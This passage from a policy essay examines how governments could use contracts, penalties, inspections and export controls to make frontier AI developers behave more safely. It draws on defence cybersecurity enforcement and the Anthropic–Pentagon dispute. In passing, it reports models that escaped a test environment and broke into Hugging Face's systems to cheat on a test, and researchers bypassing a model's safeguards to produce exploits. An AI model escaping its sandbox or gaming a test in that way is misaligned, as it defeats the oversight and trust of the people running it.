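q(R + F) ≥ G.

With a 50% chance of detection and a gain of 16.5, the developer must stand to lose 33 to be deterred. If the government has paid the developer 19 and can recover it all, a further penalty of 14 is enough. If the government has paid nothing, or can't get the money back, the penalty must be the full 33. A recoverable payment therefore works as a deposit as well as a reward. Because an assurance contract needs almost no payment to attract signatures, it leaves the government little to recover and needs a heavier penalty to prevent breaches.

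These figures assume that a developer keeps the lead it gained by cheating, as it would if the government discovered the breach only after the race was over. If inspectors discover it in time to undo the lead, the developer profits only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

q(R + F) ≥ (1 − q)G.

If the chance of detection is 50%, the required loss falls to 16.5, so taking back the payment of 19 is enough punishment. The table shows the further penalty needed in each case.

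| Chance of detection | Late discovery, nothing to recover | Late discovery, 19 recovered | Early discovery, 19 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 33 | 14 | 0 |
| 25% | 66 | 47 | 30.5 |
| 10% | 165 | 146 | 129.5 |

If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty after a late discovery exceeds the whole prize of 100, so even a winner could not pay it from its winnings. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% cuts the further penalty from 47 to 14, which suggests a government should usually spend on inspectors before seeking harsher punishments.

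Late discovery creates other problems too. A lone racer causes a disaster 20% of the time, and if the government can collect nothing after a disaster, the required loss at 50% detection rises from 33 to 41.25. If a court takes five years to impose the penalty and the developer discounts future money at 15% a year, the penalty must roughly double. A company that has just won a race to transformative AI may also be able to ignore the court.

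### Remedies from mild to severe

The mildest remedy is to pay in stages and withhold the rest after a breach. This needs milestones that someone other than the developer can confirm. Suppose the government pays the 19 in ten equal instalments and discovers a breach after the sixth. It can then withhold only 7.6, and if it can't recover the earlier instalments, it must find the remaining 25.4 elsewhere. Paying most of the money at the end gives the government more leverage, although the developer must then trust it to pay. But losing an instalment would matter little to a company with Anthropic's $131 billion on hand.

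The government can withhold money only for a breach it detects, so the contract also needs rights of audit and inspection. Inspectors need access to records, staff and data centres, and enough skill to understand what they find. The General Services Administration's AI clause relies instead on self-reporting by contractors. A contractor must notify the government of a material violation within 72 hours, and shows compliance partly through statements from its subcontractors, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A very rich developer can outbid the government for skilled inspectors, and its lawyers can dispute each request for access while training continues.

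Many contracts give a supplier notice of a breach and some time to cure it. This is sensible for honest mistakes that the supplier can reverse. But a developer that has spent two months training a forbidden model still has the model after it stops training. If stopping were the only consequence, cheating would be worth trying whenever it might go undetected. The contract could withhold the right to cure from developers that deliberately broke a training limit, and bar them from using the model.

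A clawback recovers money already paid. It works only if the contract defines the breach precisely, the government has evidence that will persuade a court, and the developer can still repay. But having to repay is a weak deterrent for rich developers. If a breach has a 50% chance of being detected, the threat of losing a $200 million payment deters only breaches worth less than $100 million to the developer, which is little more than half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

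The contract could require a developer that breaches it to pay a fixed sum, such as the further 14 in the example. American courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable forecast of the harm and is not meant to punish. The government could argue that the sum meets this test, because a developer that races alone raises the risk of disaster from 5% to 20%. If a disaster would cost the public 152, the break-even figure from the earlier example, the expected harm is 22.8, well above 14. A court might still find the estimate too speculative. The government could also ask each developer to deposit the sum with a third party when it signs, which a wealthy developer could do more easily.

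Termination ends the contract and any future payments under it. It works best against a supplier that depends on public sales and that the government can replace. If every public customer left Anthropic, the company would lose about $55 million a year in profit, at the margin used earlier. The government might suffer more than the company, and may hesitate to punish a supplier it needs.

Liability under the False Claims Act is more serious. A contractor that knowingly submits a false claim owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 per claim at 2023 rates, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and, if they succeed, usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In the worked example,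 triple damages on a payment of 19 come to 57, which is enough to deter cheating once the chance of detection exceeds 29%.

Liability under the False Claims Act requires a false statement, so the contract should make the developer certify specific facts, for instance that it has trained no model above a stated size. A promise of "adequate" safety is too vague to prove false. The Act also normally requires a claim for payment, so it offers little help with voluntary testing agreements that involve no payment.

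Debarment excludes a firm from all new federal contracts, usually for no more than three years. To debar a firm, an agency needs evidence of serious misconduct and other suppliers to turn to. Three years of debarment would cost Anthropic about $165 million in profit. The harm to private sales could be larger, as Anthropic argued when the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

Suppose the government used all these remedies against Anthropic and a court counted the full price of a $200 million contract as damages. Triple damages, including the refund, would be $600 million, and debarment would bring the total to $765 million, about four days' revenue. Penalties of that size could enforce some modest terms. If delaying a model by three months would cost Anthropic 5% of a quarter's revenue, or about $380 million after subtracting computing costs, the remedies would deter a breach if the chance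 of detection were at least about 50%. But in the example of a $100 billion prize, a developer would gain $16.5 billion by cheating, so the remedies would fail to deter it even if detection were certain.

### Cybersecurity terms in defence contracts

American defence contracts provide the best-documented test of these remedies. Since 2016, the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Contractors attested to their own compliance, which was due by December 31, 2017, according to a presentation by the Pentagon's assessment centre, DIBCAC (2020).

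In the first thorough checks, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found deficiencies at all nine contractors it assessed from its sample, in basic matters such as passwords and known software vulnerabilities. The sample was not random, so it can't show how common the failures were. More tellingly, the offices awarding the contracts had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contractors held sensitive information.

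By 2023, the DoD Office of Inspector General had assessed 29 contractors in five audits. In four of the five, auditors found contractors that didn't enforce strong passwords or a second form of identification at login. Officials were also slow to act on the findings. Of the audits' 116 recommendations, 24 were still open that October, some after four years.

The Justice Department began using the False Claims Act against such failures systematically in October 2021. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score the Contractor Knew Was False* describes a contractor that reported a positive security score although its own assessment had produced −142. The contractor did not correct the score until three months after it received a subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million to settle. The paper counts seven cybersecurity settlements in 2025. Larger firms have paid somewhat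 more. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, settled for $9 million in 2022, and Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business settled for $8.4 million in 2025. By comparison, Anthropic earned $4.6 million about every 36 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### Nine years without mandatory outside checks

In 2020, the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which accredited outside firms would assess many contractors every three years. Small businesses complained about the cost, and the Pentagon simplified the scheme in 2021. The rule establishing the revised programme took effect on December 16, 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025). The first phase began in November 2025 and still relied on self-assessment, with outside certification to follow on November 10, 2026.

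The Pentagon suspended that second phase on July 13, 2026. According to its *About CMMC* page, it will rely on self-assessments and selected government assessments in the meantime. So nearly nine years after the original deadline, the Pentagon still had no general requirement for outside certification. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October.

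Cost was the main reason for the suspension. Government research suggested that the rule would drive many firms out of defence work when the military urgently needed their innovations, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The law firm Troutman (2026) cites Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment. If the two figures are comparable, about two thirds of the cost comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, and would remain without the outside assessor.

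Assessor capacity was another concern. ExecutiveGov reported that about 80,000 contractors needed outside certification, but only about 2,000 had obtained it by August 2026, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the body that accredits the assessors. To assess all 80,000 every three years, each of the roughly 110 accredited firms would have to complete about 240 assessments a year, nearly one every working day.

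The assessors need checking too. After auditing how the Pentagon authorises them, the DoD Office of Inspector General made ten recommendations and warned that poor authorisation could let unqualified firms certify contractors. The same office found that an earlier interim rule on assessments did not cover contracts already signed. An AI contract should therefore include inspection rights from the start.

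The CMMC cybersecurity scores that US defense contractors give themselves have improved, but their confidence in those scores has fallen, according to annual surveys by CyberSheath, a consulting firm (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). A perfect score is 110 (Poireault, 2026), and scores can be negative because contractors lose points for each requirement they miss.

| Year | Average self-assessed score | Contractors highly confident in their score |
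|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

In the 2026 survey of 302 contractors, only 1% considered themselves fully ready for an outside assessment. Among firms that had undergone one, 63% passed on the first attempt. These companies had annual revenues of $1 million or less, and CyberSheath has a commercial interest in the subject. By contrast, 96% of respondents to another survey, reported by MeriTalk, were confident that their score would hold up, but only 60% had a current score on file.

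The table may show that contractors became more honest as outside checks and prosecutions drew closer. The surveys can't establish this, but it is consistent with The Cyber AB's experience with its own security. The organization admits that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" of the government assessment that followed, and notes that employees who report a problem to their bosses may seem to be confessing to poor work. It concludes that self-assessment has failed even with the threat of liability under the False Claims Act. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the inspector general's audits support it.

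MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey taken after the suspension, in which 78% of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it, while 22% had delayed or slowed down. Only 23% of the main contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. The survey came from Redspin, whose vice president is a certified assessor, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most.

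The Pentagon uses its own inspectors to check how contractors protect classified information. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that they conducted more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 violations. Government inspection is probably the better model for frontier AI. A government would have only a few developers to inspect, and these developers could easily afford the cost that led the Pentagon to suspend outside certification.

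### What inspectors can verify about AI training

An inspector enforcing a limit on AI training has to confirm that something is absent, such as a model larger than the contract allows. This is harder than the job of defence assessors, who look for safeguards that should be present.

Secretly training a large model is easier to detect because it takes so much computing. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in ARI's proposed federal rules, would then take about 32,000 such chips for 90 days. An inspector can count that many chips and measure the electricity they use. But if the developer has a million chips, the secret run would use only about 3% of them, and the electricity it used could be mistaken for extra demand from customers. Inspectors would need records of which jobs ran on which chips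 and a way to verify them, perhaps by repeating a random sample of the recorded training steps. They would also have to look for chips that the developer rented elsewhere.

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal to regulate AI models much as the United States certifies aircraft, would have a regulator authorise large training runs in advance and monitor them. It identifies unauthorised deployment, including use inside the company, as a major challenge and calls for urgent research into tracking computing use. The American arrangements of 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned finished models instead. For example, when METR detected faster progress in OpenAI's pretraining this year, it relied on figures that OpenAI had supplied. Anthropic's willingness to let outside evaluators work inside the company could give them much better evidence if the terms include access to training records.

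Test results are easier to verify because evaluators can run the tests themselves. They can also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and later confirm that the developer released the same model, but they can't use it to check a model that the developer never submitted. Tests are also better at proving danger than safety. If a model helps an evaluator design a weapon, it has that ability, but if it fails to help, a better prompt or some extra training might still bring the ability out.

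Inspections of a developer's security soon go out of date. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, criticised defence certification for this reason, saying "Compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She wants continuous checks instead of occasional ones. The case for continuous checks also applies to AI developers, which constantly add new chips, staff and software.

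The purpose of research may be the hardest thing to verify. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work and also make the model more useful. A better training method can fit in a few pages of notes, so counting chips would not reveal it. Inspectors could interview staff and read internal plans, but they would often have to rely on judgement, which a developer could dispute in court.

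Employees could expose much of what inspectors miss. If 20 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The False Claims Act could make reporting very attractive because whistleblowers can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, which would be $90 million to $180 million if triple damages came to $600 million. Employees the Act doesn't cover have patchier protection. For instance, California's 2025 law on frontier AI mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks.

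Whistleblowing will become less reliable if AI takes over more of the research. If only five people knew about the secret run, the chance of a report would fall to 23%. In the worked example, the further penalty needed after a late discovery would then rise from about 7 to 54, even if the government recovered its whole payment.

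## When the government is the unreliable party

A developer that signs a contract also risks bearing the cost of the safety terms and then finding that the government doesn't keep its side. The government can fail in four ways. It may depend so heavily on a supplier that it won't punish a breach. A new administration may cancel what the last one promised. Officials may use their power under a contract for purposes unrelated to safety. Or the government may want faster development more than safer development, and write its contracts accordingly.

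An unreliable government has to pay more for the same result. In the worked example, a developer facing a racing rival needed more than 19 to be careful. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the government won't pay, it needs a promise of more than 19/0.7 = 27.1. With a prize of $10 billion, that raises the promised payment by about $810 million per developer. Similarly, if the government punishes only half of the breaches it proves, the loss needed to deter cheating at 50% detection doubles from 33 to 66.

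### Why aid donors pay when conditions are broken

Foreign aid is probably the best-studied case of a payer that doesn't enforce its own conditions. In the 1980s and 1990s, the World Bank lent money to poor countries on condition that they reform their economies. In *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), the economist Jakob Svensson found no clear link between the share of a promised loan that the Bank paid out and whether the country had carried out the reforms. The economist Paul Collier noted that Kenya's government had promised the Bank the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years, each time in exchange for aid.

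Svensson attributes this to donors setting money aside for each country in advance. If a country breaks its conditions, the donor's officials in charge of that money can withhold it, but they gain little because they can't easily spend it elsewhere. The country knows this and has less reason to reform. Svensson had also pointed out in an earlier paper that cutting off a government would hurt the poor people the donor cares about.

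An agency that relies on one developer's models is in much the same position. It has a budget for AI, its staff use the product every day, and cutting off the developer would disrupt their work.

Svensson suggested that donors commit a total sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. Money withheld from one country then goes to another that has done better, so the donor gives up less by withholding it. A government could likewise promise $800 million to four developers as a group and divide it by their safety results. A developer that broke its terms would lose its share to its rivals, though this works less well if all four break the same term. In the earlier paper, Svensson also found that a donor could gain by handing part of its budget to an agency less concerned about poverty, because that agency's threats would be more believable. For AI, the equivalent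 would be an enforcement body that doesn't use the developers' products.

The record of foreign aid also suggests that conditions have limited influence. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied more than 200 World Bank reform programmes and found that success depended mainly on the country's own politics, not on the Bank's effort in preparing and supervising the programme. Conditions on AI developers may similarly work best when the developers are already almost willing to comply.

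### Intel's renegotiated subsidy

American chip subsidies show how quickly terms can change after an election. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories. In November 2024, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion, which it would pay as the company reached agreed milestones. Intel also accepted a profit-sharing term and limits on expanding in China.

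The Trump administration took office two months later. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that some of the awards seemed overly generous and that the department was renegotiating them. In August, Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign. About two weeks later, Intel announced that the government would take a 9.9% stake in the company for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of the subsidy and $3.2 billion came from a separate programme for secure military chips.

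The deal added a price and also removed conditions. It cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. Intel then disclosed that the amended contract dropped the earlier milestones and that the company had received the $5.7 billion sooner than planned. Some limits remained, including those on share buybacks and expansion in certain countries.

Taxpayers may profit from the shares, but the government gave up its main way to make Intel build the factories on schedule. Ownership also gives the government a reason not to enforce terms that would hurt the company. If it owned 10% of an AI developer worth $1 trillion, and a safety delay cut the developer's value by 5%, the government would lose $5 billion on paper.

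A developer considering a long-term safety contract would have to plan for this kind of revision, and for cancellation. President Trump revoked the data-centre order six months after President Biden signed it.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company became one of four developers with Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers in which the four agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

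Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its models or block a prohibited use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

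In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every developer by ordering that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" comply.

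On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The formal designation followed on March 3.

The Pentagon argued mainly that a military should not have to depend on limits set by a supplier. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic had told officials to call for authorisation in real time if they wanted an exception to a prohibition. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a later version of the model to reflect the company's own moral judgements. The America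 First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* likewise argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

Anthropic argued that its prohibitions reflected what its models could safely do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic believed that a promise to stay within the law was not enough on surveillance, because AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address". The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

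The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a company with no military use for Claude should have to choose between Anthropic and its own defence contracts.

### Two courts, two laws

The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each separately. One, from 2010, lets the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of sensitive systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to its use.

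On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims in the case about the 2010 law. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. The law covers only the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

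The Pentagon's conduct weakened its case for declaring Anthropic a threat. It had earlier threatened Anthropic with a law for companies essential to national defence. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

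Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier or lawfully end its contracts. In an earlier ruling, in March, Lin wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

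The judges disagreed most about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority reasoned that manipulating something can simply mean controlling it skilfully, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, raises the same concern.

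Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott, while the appeals court's ruling leaves Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

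### Contract terms that loosen safeguards

A purchasing condition can loosen safeguards as easily as tighten them. Hegseth's January memo put its "any lawful use" order under a heading that read in part "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The General Services Administration's clause, which overrides developers' own terms, could also loosen safeguards in civilian contracts.

When a buyer demands looser terms from every developer, it recreates the original dilemma, because a developer that keeps a restriction loses the contract to a rival that drops it. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the company's concerns. Developers could protect a restriction by all insisting on it, but an agreement to do so might break antitrust law.

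The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and neither prohibition affected how fast Anthropic trained its models. The dispute affects racing mainly indirectly, by changing what developers expect from a government contract. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance that a contract will lead to a dispute that costs it $2.5 billion in profit. The expected loss of $25 million is more than the $22 million surplus estimated earlier for a $200 million contract. The developer would do better to refuse the contract, even if the safety terms cost it nothing.

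A government that has punished one developer for being too cautious will find it harder to convince others that it will reward caution. The next administration may also want the opposite of what this one wants, so a developer can't be sure that a safeguard it builds to satisfy the government now will still be welcome in four years.

### The June 2026 export controls

The government soon used a different power over the same company, this time to demand more safety. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence. The rule covered even Anthropic's own staff, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

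Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

Lutnick withdrew the controls almost 20 days later, after Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in its models and report malicious use;
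- give the government access to frontier models before release;
- share information quickly about ways around its safeguards;
- set aside computing power for joint research;
- work towards a security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, checked the filter and called it "extraordinarily strong".

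These safety commitments are more specific than any in the General Services Administration's clause, and the government paid nothing for them. Threatening to close a developer's private market is far more powerful than offering a contract worth about a day's revenue. But the commitments bound only Anthropic. A rival could keep selling its models during the shutdown and didn't have to accept the same terms afterwards, so Anthropic gained no assurance that it wouldn't lose customers by being cautious.

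Lutnick's letter allowed the government to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no process for contesting the decision. A developer that doesn't know what would lead the government to withdraw its models can't work out which precautions would keep them on the market.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Spencer Fane considers this a different kind of incident because the models acted on their own initiative. With a published standard, both companies would have known what response to expect. On August 3, five senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict models and how a company could challenge a restriction.

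### Making the government's promises more reliable

| How the government fails | What could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It won't punish a supplier it needs | Several suppliers, a shared budget and an outside enforcer | All suppliers break the same term |
| It changes its mind after an election | A statute, multi-year funds and compensation for cancellation | Congress changes the law |
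| It uses its power for other ends | Published criteria and a hearing before any penalty | Courts defer to claims of national security |
| It wants speed more than safety | Minimum safety terms that agencies can't waive | Lawmakers want speed too |

Ordinary procurement law gives developers little protection if the government changes its mind. Most federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. A developer that had reorganised its training to satisfy a five-year contract could lose most of the benefit if the government cancelled after one year. A safety contract could set a cancellation payment high enough to cover what the developer had spent on complying.

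The Supreme Court has held the government to promises of this kind. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules, and Congress then abolished those rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court ruled that Congress could change the law but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. A developer could therefore expect damages, but they would not restore the rivals' commitments that had made its own restraint feasible.

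Multi-year funding reduces the risk that a government's promise lapses with the annual budget. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for the following ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks, so that companies would have a reason to develop them. Even so, Congress later moved some of the money to other purposes.

An international scheme to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries went further. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation made legally binding commitments worth $1.5 billion. They published the characteristics a vaccine needed, an independent committee judged whether each vaccine had them, and the World Bank guaranteed the money, so manufacturers didn't have to trust any one donor's goodwill. An AI version could promise payments to every developer whose models passed published tests run by an independent body. But safety is harder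 to define than a vaccine's characteristics, and the tests would need regular revision.

Independent adjudication matters most for severe penalties. Contractors can already take payment disputes to specialised boards and courts, which mostly award money after the harm is done. A company that could lose its customers within hours needs a hearing before the penalty, or a penalty order that lapses unless a court extends it, as ARI proposed for emergency powers. Courts may still be cautious. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in military supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

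### Constitutional and statutory limits

The Constitution limits what the government can demand in return for money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require the American groups that had sued to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving funds to fight HIV. It held that the government may set conditions that define the programme it funds, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that programme. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) cited this case in support of Anthropic.

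Most AI safety terms should pass this test, because they govern what a developer does. A contract could require a developer to test its models or protect their weights, but it probably couldn't require it to publicly support a slowdown or stop lobbying against regulation. Terms on what a model may say are harder to classify.

The Anthropic rulings leave the government's basic power to set safety conditions intact. Lin accepted that the government can choose its suppliers, and the appeals court treated refusing a contract term as conduct rather than speech. A developer that lost a contract for refusing safety tests would therefore find it hard to claim that the government had violated its freedom of speech. The appeals court also read "supply-chain risk" broadly, which could help a future administration exclude a developer with weak safeguards but also makes the power easy to abuse.

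Agencies also need authority from Congress, and the lack of it may be the more practical obstacle to terms that cover a whole company. In 2021, President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a law that lets the president make procurement economical and efficient. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the requirement, finding that the law probably did not authorise it. A fourth upheld it, but Biden withdrew it before the Supreme Court could settle the question. A limit on how a developer trains models that the government never buys could face the same objection, unless Congress authorised it.

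### Contracts as a substitute for law

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that procurement is a poor way to govern military AI. An agency and a supplier negotiate a contract without the public debate that precedes a law. The contract binds only those two parties, and they can change it. Decisions such as when the military may use AI for surveillance affect people who have no part in the negotiation.

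The Pentagon dispute supports much of this critique. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the four developers' contract papers, and many of the pages it received were heavily redacted. Apart from existing law, only a usage policy that Anthropic couldn't enforce restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance. Neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have needed to decide whether the military could use AI this way if Congress had done so.

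Defenders of contracts can reply that the alternative is often no rule at all. An agency can write a clause in months, and legislators can later copy one that works, as they did with car safety standards. Contracts can also include more detailed requirements than a legislature could agree on. This reply is more persuasive for technical terms, such as testing and security, than for questions about the government's own powers. It is also weaker for limits on racing, because these need to bind the developers that would refuse to sign.

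Congress went into the November 2026 elections without passing a general law on frontier AI. The most detailed bipartisan proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to Spencer Fane, it would require transparency reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, along with independent verification and whistleblower protections. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. The reports and verification would give developers better evidence about their rivals, but the draft's main provisions would not limit the pace of development.

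Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, when any unpassed bills from the current Congress will lapse. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.
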